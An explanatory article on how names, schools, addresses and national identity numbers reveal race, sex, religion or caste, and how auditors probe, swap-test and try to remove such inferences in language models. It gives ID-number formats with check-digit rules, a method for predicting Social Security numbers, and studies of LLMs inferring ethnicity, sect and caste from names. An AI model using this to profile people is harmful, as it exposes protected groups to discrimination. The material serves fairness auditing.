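# Identifiers that reveal protected attributes: what models infer from them, and whether the inference can be removed

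## Protected attributes, identifiers and three questions to ask of a model

A record about a person can reveal their race, sex, religion or caste without stating it. When an employer or a lender gives such records to a language model, the model may infer the attribute and may act on it.

In an invented example, Imani Washington applies for a job as a credit analyst. The employer doesn't want race or sex to affect the decision, so its software deletes both fields before a language model reads the application and recommends whether to offer an interview. The software leaves in the name, an economics degree from Spelman College, and a ZIP code in a part of Atlanta where most residents are Black. American parents give the name Imani mostly to girls, and mostly in Black families. Spelman is a historically Black college for women, so the degree alone makes both deleted fields nearly certain. The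 ZIP code suggests race but not sex. These inferences could be wrong, since people of any race can live at that address, but a guess based on the whole application would seldom be wrong.

### What stays in the file

The deleted fields held protected attributes, which are traits that law or policy forbids using as the basis for certain decisions. For employment in the United States, *Who is protected from employment discrimination?*, from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), lists race, color, religion, sex (including pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status), national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information. Lists differ by country and by kind of decision. India's constitution, for example, names caste, which is not on the EEOC's list.

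An identifier is a detail that names or locates a person in a record, such as an identity number, a name, a school, an address or a ZIP code. The employer needs identifiers for ordinary purposes, such as writing to the applicant and checking the degree. Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that a name is not usually a protected attribute, but an algorithm could internally infer gender from it and then exploit any correlations in its training data.

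That possibility makes the name a proxy, an input that is statistically linked to a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Many proxies are not identifiers. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025), which argues that US law has no clear test for proxies, gives the example of a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but marks down employees who take more paternity leave. Whether an input is a proxy can also depend on the population. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes a hypothetical input whose link to a protected attribute is absent across the world, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A vendor who sells hiring software worldwide could correctly conclude that this input is not a proxy, while an employer who uses the software in Atlanta could correctly conclude that it is. Inputs can also act as proxies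 in combination. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better guide to whether its members are immigrants when combined with the country they live in.

Leaving protected attributes out of the input is called fairness through unawareness, or blindness. Researchers have long thought it inadequate because of redundant encoding, in which several inputs carry the same attribute, so deleting one leaves the others. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) included discrimination through redundant encodings among the abuses its definition of fairness was meant to rule out. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls unawareness ineffective "precisely for this reason", and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives an example much like the one above, in which résumés omit gender and ethnicity but location still encodes them.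 If the employer also deleted the name from the Atlanta file, the college would still reveal both race and sex, and if the college were deleted too, the ZIP code would still hint at race.

Withholding variables that reveal a protected attribute often also removes criteria that justifiably bear on the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst for this point in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. For example, the line that names Spelman also shows that the applicant has a degree in economics.

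### Recovery, representation and dependence

Someone who complains that the employer's model "knows" Imani Washington is a Black woman could mean several things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it settled another. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Can anyone recover the attribute from the input?
2. Does the model represent the attribute?
3. Does the model's decision depend on the attribute?

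Tschantz shows how easily people shift from the question about recovery to the question about dependence in ordinary speech, where they use the word "proxy" for both. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation in the world, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" is an accusation against a particular model.

Whether a protected attribute can be recovered from an identifier depends on the data and the population, so an investigator can study recovery without running the model. One tool for this is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard US method for estimating race from surname and place of residence. But a given model may be unable to extract information that a statistician can. For example, a screening program that reads only the field for years of experience computes nothing from the name, even though the name is in the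 file. Tschantz gives the example of an attribute that equals the product of two inputs. Together the inputs reveal the attribute perfectly, but a model that can only add up weighted inputs cannot compute the product and would struggle to reconstruct the attribute. Similarly, a language model whose training data contained few Indian surnames could fail to infer a caste that the applicant's neighbors would recognize immediately.

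*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets conditions for a model to represent an attribute, and two of them are useful here: some internal state must carry information about the attribute, and the model must be able to exploit that information. The second condition matters because the first is easy to meet. Any model that reads the file has the letters of "Imani" in its input and so, in a trivial sense, has everything that follows from them. Even a model that meets every condition may not use the attribute in a given task. A model asked to add up the months of employment in the application may well have worked out that the applicant is a woman, since it has to be ready to write "she", but the total would be the same for a man.

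A model with no representation of race can still make decisions that harm people of one racial origin, so examining the model's internals does not settle whether its decisions are safe. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in one postcode tend to default, and refuses applicants who live there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals harm people of one origin, even if nothing in the system corresponds to race.

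### How to look inside a model, and how to test it from outside

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A familiar name may be one token and a rarer spelling several; in an example from Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Emily can be a single token where Emilee becomes "Emi" and "lee". The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The lists at each layer are the model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how a layer works in a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude: it reads the current list and adds to it,

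$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the list once attention has made its addition. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at "economics" can take in something from "Spelman". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) reworks the numbers at each position separately and often supplies facts from training, for instance that Spelman is a college for women. After the last layer the model turns the activations into a probability for every possible next token, "invite" and "reject" among them. Activations are new for each text. The weights, which determine how every layer computes, are what training sets, and they stay fixed while the model reads.

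People cannot read race or sex directly from thousands of such numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from them. To build a probe for sex, a researcher runs many applications from people whose sex is on record through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a rule such as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. Here $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are adjusted during training, and $g$ converts the result into probabilities. The probe's guesses are random at first, and training changes $W$ and $b$ a little at a time until the error stops falling. The researcher then scores the probe on applications not used in training. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form simple enough for the probe to read. The model may still not use it, since, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can hold leftovers that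 no later layer uses. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) records a concern in the field that a very flexible probe may work out for itself something the network never uses. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about the model.

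A swap audit needs no view of the inside. The auditor sends in the application twice, once from Imani Washington and once from, say, Emily Olson, with every other word the same, and compares the recommendations. Write $m$ for the model, $p$ and $p'$ for the two names and $x'$ for the rest of the file. In the definition that Tschantz adapts from earlier work, the name has influence if

$$m(x', p) \neq m(x', p')$$

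for some choice of names and file. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so an auditor compares the probability of "invite" and not a single answer. One pair of names is thin evidence in any case. Names differ in the age, class and religion they suggest as well as in race, and, as Nayeem and Rafiei stress, two names that look equivalent to a person can enter the model as different numbers of tokens.

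Redundant encoding makes a swap audit harder to interpret, whether or not the swap changes the decision. In the altered file, Emily Olson still went to Spelman. If the model infers race from the college, changing the name may not change the decision, and an auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that race plays no part. When a swap does change the decision, the cause may be something other than the protected attribute. For example, a model could favor one ZIP code over another because the commute is shorter. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia would use it for an obvious medical reason, and it would be odd to call that using a proxy for race.

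### Changing the input, the activations or the weights

Suppose the audits show that the employer's model does hold race against the applicant. There are three places to intervene.

Changing the input means deleting the identifier, replacing it with a neutral one, or adding an instruction to disregard it. Anyone can do this, even with a model that runs on another company's servers. Deletion is the only remedy that removes information before the model reads the input. Its effect is limited by redundant encoding, where other details in the input reveal the same attribute. It also leaves the model unchanged, so the model will treat the next file that contains a revealing detail as it did before. An instruction is weaker than deletion because the model can still read the identifier.

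To change the activations, an engineer lets the model read the whole file and alters the numbers partway through. The usual handle is a direction, a vector in activation space along which the attribute varies, often the difference between two groups' mean activations. If $w$ is that direction, the engineer can subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

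Concept erasure is a stricter version of this that aims to prevent any probe of a stated class from predicting the attribute. Barez and colleagues warn that such edits can leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts. The edits also require access to the model's internals. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that every intervention of this sort leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behavior can reappear if someone removes or bypasses the added code.

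Retraining the weights changes the model itself, so there is no separate component to switch off. A developer might train the model to give matching recommendations for files that differ only in the name, or attempt unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge or an ability from the weights. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), divides methods into those meant to remove information and those meant to suppress it, which means stopping it from affecting outputs whether or not it remains in the model. On the survey's account, removal has to involve the weights, but changing the weights doesn't necessarily remove the information. A developer can train a model to reply "I don't know" when someone asks for an applicant's race, but the model may still have everything it needs to work out the race. In hiring, it could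 decline to name the race and still use it in its recommendations. A filter on the model's output has a similar weakness, because it can block the words "Black woman" but can't detect from the word "reject" whether race affected the decision.

### Why the inference can return

Most discussion of making a model forget concerns facts that it stores, such as a person's telephone number. A model instead infers Imani Washington's race by combining the name and college in her file with general knowledge about names and colleges. It can do this even if she does not appear in the training data. As long as the identifier stays in the input, the model can infer her race again.

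*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with the same structure. A developer deletes one person's data and retrains the model from scratch, which the unlearning literature calls the "gold standard". The training data still describe many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details. These supply what the retrained model lacks, so it generalizes from the similar people and reveals something about that person's health, even though the deletion was complete.

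Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a good boundary for deleting general knowledge from a model. A narrow deletion misses material that supports the same output, and a broad one also removes things nobody meant to delete. For the Atlanta application, a broad deletion would remove every text that connects Spelman with women or Imani with Black families, and the resulting model could not answer a plain question about the college's history. A more modest aim is suppression, which leaves the knowledge in place but keeps it from affecting the hiring decision. Suppression has to work on each new file, including those with names and colleges that nobody tried while building the fix.

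## Measuring what an identifier gives away

Some identifiers encode an attribute directly. Many governments include a person's sex, birthplace or citizenship in the identity number and publish the format, so anyone with the number can read off the attribute. Names, addresses and schools only change the probability that a person has a given attribute, and measuring that change requires population data and Bayes' rule.

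### Attributes written into identity numbers

Take the invented South African identity number 920230 2417 0 8 7. Its birth date, 30 February, does not exist, so the number belongs to nobody. South Africa's *Identification Regulations, 1998* assign a meaning to each group of digits:

| Digits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 920230 | Date of birth: year, month, day |
| 7 | 2 | Sex: 0–4 female, 5–9 male |
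| 8–10 | 417 | Serial number |
| 11 | 0 | Citizenship: 0 citizen, 1 non-citizen |
| 12 | 8 | Index number, 8 for almost everyone |
| 13 | 7 | Check digit |

The check digit lets a computer catch typing errors. The regulations give no formula for it, but validation software uses the Luhn rule, familiar from bank cards. Counting from the left, the software adds the digits in odd places (9 + 0 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15). It then doubles each digit in an even place, adds together the digits of any two-digit result, and sums the values (4 + 4 + 0 + 8 + 5 + 7 = 28). The total is 43, so the check digit is 7, which brings it up to 50, the next multiple of ten.

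Under apartheid, the number also encoded race. Maloi's *Identity by numbers* reproduces the official explanation of the twelfth digit, which stood for "population group": 0 for white, 1 for Cape Coloured, 4 for Chinese, 5 for Indian, and so on up to 7. The list has no code for Black South Africans. The state had stopped treating them as citizens once it set up the Bantustans, the territories it assigned to them, and it changed their numbers accordingly. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Apartheid Legislation*, the Identification Act of 1986 ended the coding of race from 1 July that year. The number kept its length, and the twelfth digit is now an uninformative 8.

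South Africa's ID number kept its sex digit, which gives the sex in the population register and so can expose a transgender person whose documents and appearance differ. GroundUp's *Home Affairs considers scrapping male and female ID numbers* (2021) reported that activists welcomed a draft government policy that offered random numbers as one option. Businesses and the electoral agency thought random numbers too expensive because voting and banking systems rely on the existing format, according to Quartz's *South Africa wants to enshrine the right to be non-binary*. The *National Identification Registration Bill*, in the Government Gazette (2023), proposed to keep birth date, gender and citizenship in the number and to forbid all other particulars. People whose gender status is not determined would get a figure unrelated to gender.

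Other countries put the information in different places. FIDIS's *Annex Composition of ID Numbers in EU countries* shows that the French number opens with 1 for a man or 2 for a woman and later gives the region of birth. In the Belgian number, a three-digit birth number follows the date of birth and is odd for men and even for women. The Council of the European Union explains in its register of identity documents that the first digit of the Romanian number combines sex with century of birth: 1 is a man born in the 1900s and 6 is a woman born in the 2000s.

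The first digit of a Thai ID number nearly reveals a person's origin, though the number does not show sex. According to *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand* (Sivakorn, Malaivongs and Rujiratanapat, 2026), a 6 covers temporary residents, illegal entrants and ethnic groups awaiting citizenship, and a 7 covers their children born in Thailand. An 8 covers legal foreign residents and people who acquired Thai nationality after May 1984. The next four digits identify the registration office, down to the district.

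### What two reforms removed

South Korea removed birthplace information from new resident registration numbers in 2020 but kept the digit that indicates sex. *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data* describes the older 13-digit number, which contained the date of birth, one digit for sex and century, four digits for the birthplace and local community center, a sequence digit, and a check digit. In May 2020 the interior ministry announced that it would randomize the last six digits, partly to stop people from inferring where someone came from, as Jo reported in *Abolition of 'Region Code' in Resident Registration Number Back Digits*. Kim, in *Abolition of Regional Codes*, dates the change to 5 October. It applies only to new or changed numbers, so unchanged older numbers still contain the region code.

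The first three digits of a US Social Security number used to reflect the state in the applicant's mailing address, though no digit ever indicated sex. The Social Security Administration has assigned numbers at random since 25 June 2011. It announced this change in July 2007, two years before a well-known demonstration of how much the old numbers revealed.

In *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, Acquisti and Gross (2009) used the Death Master File, a public list of dead people's Social Security numbers, birth dates and states of application. They sorted the records by state and birth date and found that the Social Security Administration had issued numbers in a regular order. To predict someone's first five digits, they took the most common combination among people from the same state with close birth dates. They predicted the last four digits with a regression on date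 of birth. They tested the method on more than half a million records, leaving out the target's own record each time.

For people born from 1989 to 2003, the first guess at the first five digits of a Social Security number was right 44% of the time, against 7% for those born from 1973 to 1988. Accuracy jumped when a federal program began to issue numbers as part of birth registration, which tied them closely to the date and state of birth. Numbers from small states were the easiest to guess. The method got the first five digits right for 90% of Vermont records from 1995, but for only 2% of California records from 1980. Even with up to 1,000 attempts per person, it found the complete number for only 8.5% of the later group. An agency spokesman called the suggestion that the code had been cracked "a dramatic exaggeration", according to Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From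 Public Data*.

An auditor is more likely to have a Social Security number and want to know what it reveals. Anyone can infer the state and approximate year of issue from a number issued before random assignment began, and investigators had long done this to catch impostors. Combined with a birth date, the number can also reveal national origin, even when neither does so alone. Most Americans born since 1989 got their number soon after birth, so a number issued when the holder was fifteen suggests that they came from abroad. Random assignment did not entirely end this inference, because the Social Security Administration also introduced opening digits that it had never used before 2011. A forty-year-old applicant whose number begins with one of them probably arrived as an adult.

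### Testing whether a language model reads the digits

These formats are public, so a language model may have learned them in training. The swap audit described earlier can test whether a model acts on them. The auditor changes the digit that encodes the attribute, recomputes the check digit and compares the outputs. If the check digit weren't recomputed, the altered number would be invalid, and the model might react to that.

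The South African format allows a sharper version of this test because five values of the seventh digit indicate female (0 to 4) and five indicate male (5 to 9). In the invented number above, the auditor can raise that digit from 0 to 9, which lowers the check digit from 9 to 0. Going from 920230 **4**417 0 8 5 to 920230 **5**417 0 8 4 changes the sex from female to male, while going from 3 to 4 changes just as many characters but leaves the sex the same. If the probability of "invite" jumps between 4 and 5 and stays level elsewhere, the model is inferring sex from the digit. If the probability shifts irregularly at every step, the more likely cause is how the tokenizer splits the digits. The auditor should repeat the series with many dates and serial numbers, in files that contain no other clue to sex.

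Sivakorn and colleagues give the rule for the Thai number's check digit. The first twelve digits are multiplied by 13, 12, 11 and so on down to 2, and the products are added. The sum is divided by 11, the remainder is subtracted from 11, and the last digit of the result is the check digit. In their sample number, 1234567891011, changing the first digit to 6 moves the holder from the category of Thai nationals whose births were registered promptly to the category that includes ethnic groups awaiting citizenship, and changes the check digit from 1 to 2.

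### Record numbers that should mean nothing

Organizations usually intend the numbers they assign to their records to be arbitrary, but the numbers can carry information if someone entered the records in a meaningful order. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found an example in the Chinese Mammography Database, a public collection of breast X-rays with patient identifiers like D1-0001. They trained an off-the-shelf classifier to predict whether a breast had a malignant tumor, using only the numeric part of the identifier.

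The classifier reached an AUC of 0.9926 on 331 breasts kept out of training. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The records came in long runs of one diagnosis, so the classifier only had to learn where the runs began and ended. When the researchers divided the serial numbers into tenths, the fifth, sixth and seventh tenths contained no malignant cases, and the ninth contained only malignant cases.

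The identifiers here revealed the diagnosis, not a protected attribute. They could reveal race or sex in the same way if an employer numbered job applications in order of arrival and entered all those from a recruiting visit to Spelman, a historically Black women's college, together. The researchers added this check after the dataset had passed their planned ones. Not every dataset has the problem, since the same check on a second mammography collection gave an AUC of 0.54, close to chance.

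A model can learn such runs only from the records. A language model could learn from its general training that a seventh digit of 2 means a woman, but it could learn that applicants 400 to 450 came from a women's college only if someone trained it on that employer's files or put many of them in one prompt.

### Names and addresses

Names and addresses follow no official code, but they narrow down who someone is much further than knowing their race or sex would. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (Erlich and Narayanan, 2013) measures this in bits, each of which halves the number of people who could match. In the US population, a surname supplies 12.9 bits on average and a ZIP code 13.8, compared with 1.0 for sex and 1.4 for ethnic group. A surname therefore has more than enough bits to encode race, but many American surnames are common in several racial groups and reveal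 little about it.

BISG, the surname-and-residence method introduced earlier, works out how much a particular surname and address reveal together. Lenders seldom know their applicants' race and often use BISG to estimate it, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Write $r$ for a race, $s$ for the surname and $g$ for the area. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r, s)}{\sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(g \mid k, s)},$$

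where the sum runs over all racial groups. Census tables supply $P(r \mid s)$, the racial makeup of each common surname. The trouble is $P(g \mid r, s)$. For a Black applicant named Harris, it is the share of all Black Harrises who live in this area, and no standard table gives that. BISG replaces it with $P(g \mid r)$, the share of all Black people who live there. This is the method's independence assumption: among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated.

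Census tables for an area usually give its racial makeup, $P(r \mid g)$, so one more use of Bayes' rule turns $P(g \mid r)$ into $P(r \mid g)P(g)/P(r)$. The term $P(g)$ is the same for every race and cancels, which leaves

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(r \mid g)/P(r)}{\sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(k \mid g)/P(k)}.$$

The formula divides by $P(r)$, the group's share of the whole population, because the surname and area tables both reflect that share. Multiplying them without the division would count it twice.

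With invented figures, suppose that the people with a certain surname are 40% Black, 55% white and 5% other. The applicant's area is 70% Black, 20% white and 10% other, and the country is 12%, 60% and 28%. The three products are

- Black: 0.40 × 0.70 / 0.12 = 2.333
- white: 0.55 × 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.183
- other: 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.28 = 0.018

These values add up to 2.534, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.333 / 2.534, or 92%. For an applicant with the same surname in an area that is 5% Black, 85% white and 10% other, the probability falls to 17%.

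The second result illustrates the method's most predictable error. Even if 17% is exactly right for people with that surname in that area, assigning each person to the likeliest group will record all of them as white, including the about one in six who are Black. When a surname is weak evidence of race, the estimate depends mostly on the address, so BISG tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas and white people who live in mostly Black ones.

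The independence assumption fails when a racial category combines communities with different surnames and neighborhoods. The surname Lee is common among Chinese, Korean, white and Black Americans. In an area with a large Asian population that is mostly Indian, BISG raises the probability that a local Lee is Asian, although few Indian families have the name. Surnames acquired through marriage or adoption can also cause errors. The tables cover everyone who lives in an area, while an employer's files cover only applicants. If most applicants from a mostly Black ZIP code live in a new block of expensive apartments, the ZIP code's overall racial makeup is a poor guide to theirs.

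### Schools

The natural measure for a school is the share of its students who belong to the group. The US Department of Education publishes these shares by race and sex for each college. Most colleges shift the odds that a person belongs to the group much less than Spelman does.

The share has to describe the people who could have sent the application. Enrollment figures from the years the applicant attended are better than current ones, and figures for the degree program are better than figures for the whole college. If half of a college's students are women but only a fifth of its engineering students are, the college's overall figure greatly overstates the chance that an engineering applicant is a woman.

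Adding the school to BISG as a third factor, $P(r \mid \text{school})/P(r)$, is reasonable for a college that draws students from the whole country. But it double-counts evidence for a neighborhood high school, whose enrollment largely repeats the makeup of the ZIP code. Suppose the applicant in the example above went to a local school with the same 70%, 20% and 10% makeup as the area. The extra factor would raise the probability from 92% to 99.5%, even though the school might add no information beyond the address.

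### When a feature counts as a proxy

These calculations produce a probability for one person. An organization that screens hundreds of inputs also needs a rule for deciding which of them are proxies. Sharma proposes one for inputs taken singly. Divide the values of a feature $X$ into regions, find the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group, and take the highest share. The feature is a proxy if

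$$\max_R P(Z = 1 \mid X \in R) \ge T,$$

where $Z = 1$ means membership in the group and $R$ is a region. For a surname or a school, each value can be its own region. For a quantity such as income, the user cuts the range into bands.

A single fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. To reach a 95% share, a group that makes up half the population needs a region that is 19 times as common among members as among non-members. A group that makes up 3% needs one that is about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes that ratio, called the Bayes factor $B$, and lets the threshold move. The odds of membership in a region equal $B$ times the odds in the whole population, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the group's share. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

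$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}.$$

With $B = 19$, the threshold is 0.95 for a group with half the population and about 0.37 for a group with 3%.

More familiar screens, such as correlation and mutual information, average over everyone. Mutual information measures how far the group's share at each value departs from its overall share, and weights each value by the number of people who have it. Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain value, and all of them belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population. The value reveals the group membership of everyone who has it, but the feature's mutual information is only about 0.016 (in natural-log units), compared with 0.50 for a feature that reveals everyone's membership.

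Sharma's simulations show the same problem. Each used 10,000 records, a group with a 20% share and, at $B = 19$, a threshold of 0.826:

| Simulated feature | Highest share in a region | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual trend, weak | 0.31 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| Gradual trend, strong | 0.95 | 0.315 | 0.65 |
| Narrow pocket, strong | 0.91 | 0.147 | 0.02 |
| Rare value, strong | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.19 |

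The weak trend reveals little about anyone, while the rare value almost reveals the protected attribute of everyone who has it. Yet the two have the same mutual information and nearly the same correlation, so no cutoff on either measure could sensibly separate them. Something similar happens in a well-known set of US census records, where Sharma found that "United States" as country of birth had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did. Far more people in the data were born in the United States, so a small departure from the overall rate among them adds more to the mutual information than near-certainty about a few people.

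The way the user forms the regions can determine the result. The highest share is $\pi$ if one region holds everybody, and always 1 if each person has their own region. Rare names and small colleges come close to the second case. If only three applicants attended a college and all three are Black, its share is 100%, which may be due to chance. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval and setting a minimum number of records.

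Identity numbers raise the opposite problem. If the user treats the whole South African number as a single quantity and divides it into ten bands, each band covers a span of birth dates and contains about as many women as men. The highest share stays near one half, so the number passes the test even though it directly encodes sex. The user has to split the number into its parts before applying the test.

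The test also requires knowing who belongs to the group. When a lender substitutes BISG estimates for recorded race, their uncertainty pulls every region's estimated share of members toward the average. In Sharma's example, the group makes up half the population, and the estimates average 0.9 for members and 0.1 for others. A region that is 95% members then appears to be 86%, so the lender has to lower the threshold to match. No such correction works for ZIP codes because BISG uses the address to estimate race, so the lender would be comparing the ZIP code partly with itself.

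The hardest choice is $B$, which no regulator has set. Sharma uses 19 only as an illustration and drops to 3 in a test on Californian census data. In that test, at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma were "some other race alone", just above the threshold of 28%, so education counted as a proxy. At 19 the threshold would have been 72%, and education would have passed easily. Sharma suggests taking guidance from features that lenders already regard as acceptable, such as credit scores, which would tie the standard to current industry practice. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, which include a way to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. A lender has an interest in a high $B$, though this doesn't affect the algebra.

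Sharma acknowledges that testing one feature at a time misses combinations. In the invented BISG example, if the applicants have the same racial makeup as the country, the surname has a Bayes factor of about 5 for being Black and the area has one of about 17. Each passes at $B = 19$, but together they have a Bayes factor of about 85.

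## Asking a model to name the attribute

Population data show what a statistician could infer from an identifier, and an auditor can find out what a particular language model infers by asking it. The auditor takes people whose race, religion or caste is on record, gives the model each person's name and a list of categories, and counts how often the answer matches the record. If the answers match much more often than guesses would, the model can infer the attribute but may not use it in decisions.

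### Voters in Florida and North Carolina

Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters report when they register. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used the two voter files to compare six language models with BISG. The sample from each state had 10,000 voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups. The prompt gave the voter's full name and county and told the model to return one of the listed categories and nothing else. BISG received the surname and county.

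In Florida, Gemini 3 Flash labeled 83.8% of voters correctly, and BISG labeled 68.2% correctly. The table breaks this percentage down by group for four of the methods.

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 81.7 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 72.2 | 91.6 | 61.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6 | 48.9 | 91.4 | 51.2 | 70.5 |
| BISG | 86.8 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 68.2 |

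The methods hardly differ on white and Hispanic voters. Almost all of Gemini's lead comes from Black and Asian voters, and GPT-4.1-mini identified Black voters no better than BISG did. Results in North Carolina were similar. Gemini scored 83.5% overall and BISG scored 68.9%, and for Black voters the scores were 80.0% and 53.1%.

First names account for much of the lead. Gemini was right for 69.7% of the Florida voters when given only the surname, and for 82.8% when also given the first name. A first name like Imani often makes a person's group clear when several groups share the surname. Adding the county to the surname alone raised accuracy to 76.0%, but adding it to the first name and surname raised accuracy only to 83.8%.

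Because Gemini relies less on location, it also avoids an error described earlier, in which BISG mislabels Black people in mostly white areas as white. In North Carolina, BISG mislabeled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. Gemini's errors had no statistically significant trend with income, though it was close (p = 0.06).

The comparison favors Gemini for two reasons: BISG had no first names, and the balanced sample put it at a disadvantage. When a surname is ambiguous, BISG tends to predict white, which is sensible in a mostly white country but lowers its accuracy in a sample that is only a quarter white. Weighting the Florida results to a population that is 61% white, 13% Black, 20% Hispanic and 6% Asian, roughly the US shares, gives about 87% for Gemini and 80% for BISG, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to 7. A model that answered "white" every time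 would score 25% on the balanced sample and 61% on the weighted one. A balanced sample is better for testing whether a model recognizes minorities, while weighted figures are better for estimating how many people in a real applicant pool it would label correctly.

The wording of the prompt mattered less here. Accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% across six versions tested on 300 Florida voters. In another test on 300 voters, replacing the county with a ZIP code changed nothing. Adding the voter's party raised accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, or only six more voters identified correctly.

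### Religious sects, castes and nationalities

Lebanon's voter rolls record religious sect, and Dasanaike gave the models the Arabic names of 500 voters from each of seven sects. Gemini identified the correct sect for 64.3% of voters, compared with 14% expected from guessing. It recognized 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 86.4% of Shia voters, whose names often include Hussein or Ali. But it recognized only 45.2% of Roman Orthodox voters, and its 12.2% for Roman Catholics was slightly worse than guessing. Dasanaike suggests that these two groups share naming customs with other Christian sects.

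A low score can also be due to the model. Gemini recognized 55.2% of Druze voters, while DeepSeek v3.2 recognized 5.6% from the same names. An auditor who tested only DeepSeek could easily have concluded that names don't reveal whether a voter is Druze.

In India, how much a name reveals about caste can vary by state. Dasanaike took 300 people from land records in Bihar and 300 elected village heads from Rajasthan, with each group divided equally among four official categories: Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities), Scheduled Tribes (indigenous Adivasi communities), other "backward" classes, and everyone else. Gemini identified the correct category for 74.0% of people in Bihar and 57.0% in Rajasthan. For Scheduled Castes alone, the figures were 97.3% and 48.0%. Many people in Bihar have surnames that reveal their caste, such as Paswan or Dusadh, while names in Rajasthan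 lack consistent markers. For Scheduled Tribes, Gemini was more accurate in Rajasthan (72.0%) than in Bihar (58.7%).

Another model, GLM-4.7, recognized 4.0% of Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan, but 85.3% of those in the unreserved "general" category. It probably answers "general" when a name has no caste marker. The Scheduled Caste figure was 56.0% in Bihar, so an audit that used only Rajasthani names would wrongly suggest that GLM-4.7 cannot recognize Scheduled Castes.

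The list of categories can change the result too. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose among 99 nationalities for about 7,500 names. It was right 75.9% of the time, against 48.1% for the best of six conventional classifiers trained on 60,000 similar names. When the prompt asked for one of 14 world regions instead, the model scored only 71.5%, though choosing among fewer categories should be easier. Converting its nationality answers into regions gave 86.2%, so asking for the region directly understated what the model could infer by about 15 points. The model may have grouped countries into regions differently from Inoshita.

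Prompting strategy mattered more for nationality than prompt wording did for race in Florida. Asking the model to review its first answer gave the best result, 77.6%. Making it choose a continent, then a region, then a nationality gave the worst, 61.9%, probably because an early mistake ruled out the right answer.

### Counting the people a model won't label

A model may decline to answer, and the auditor has to decide how to count those cases. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, report three measures:

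- Coverage is the share of people to whom the model gives a usable label.
- Conditional accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct.
- Total accuracy is the share of all people whom the model labels correctly, which equals coverage times conditional accuracy.

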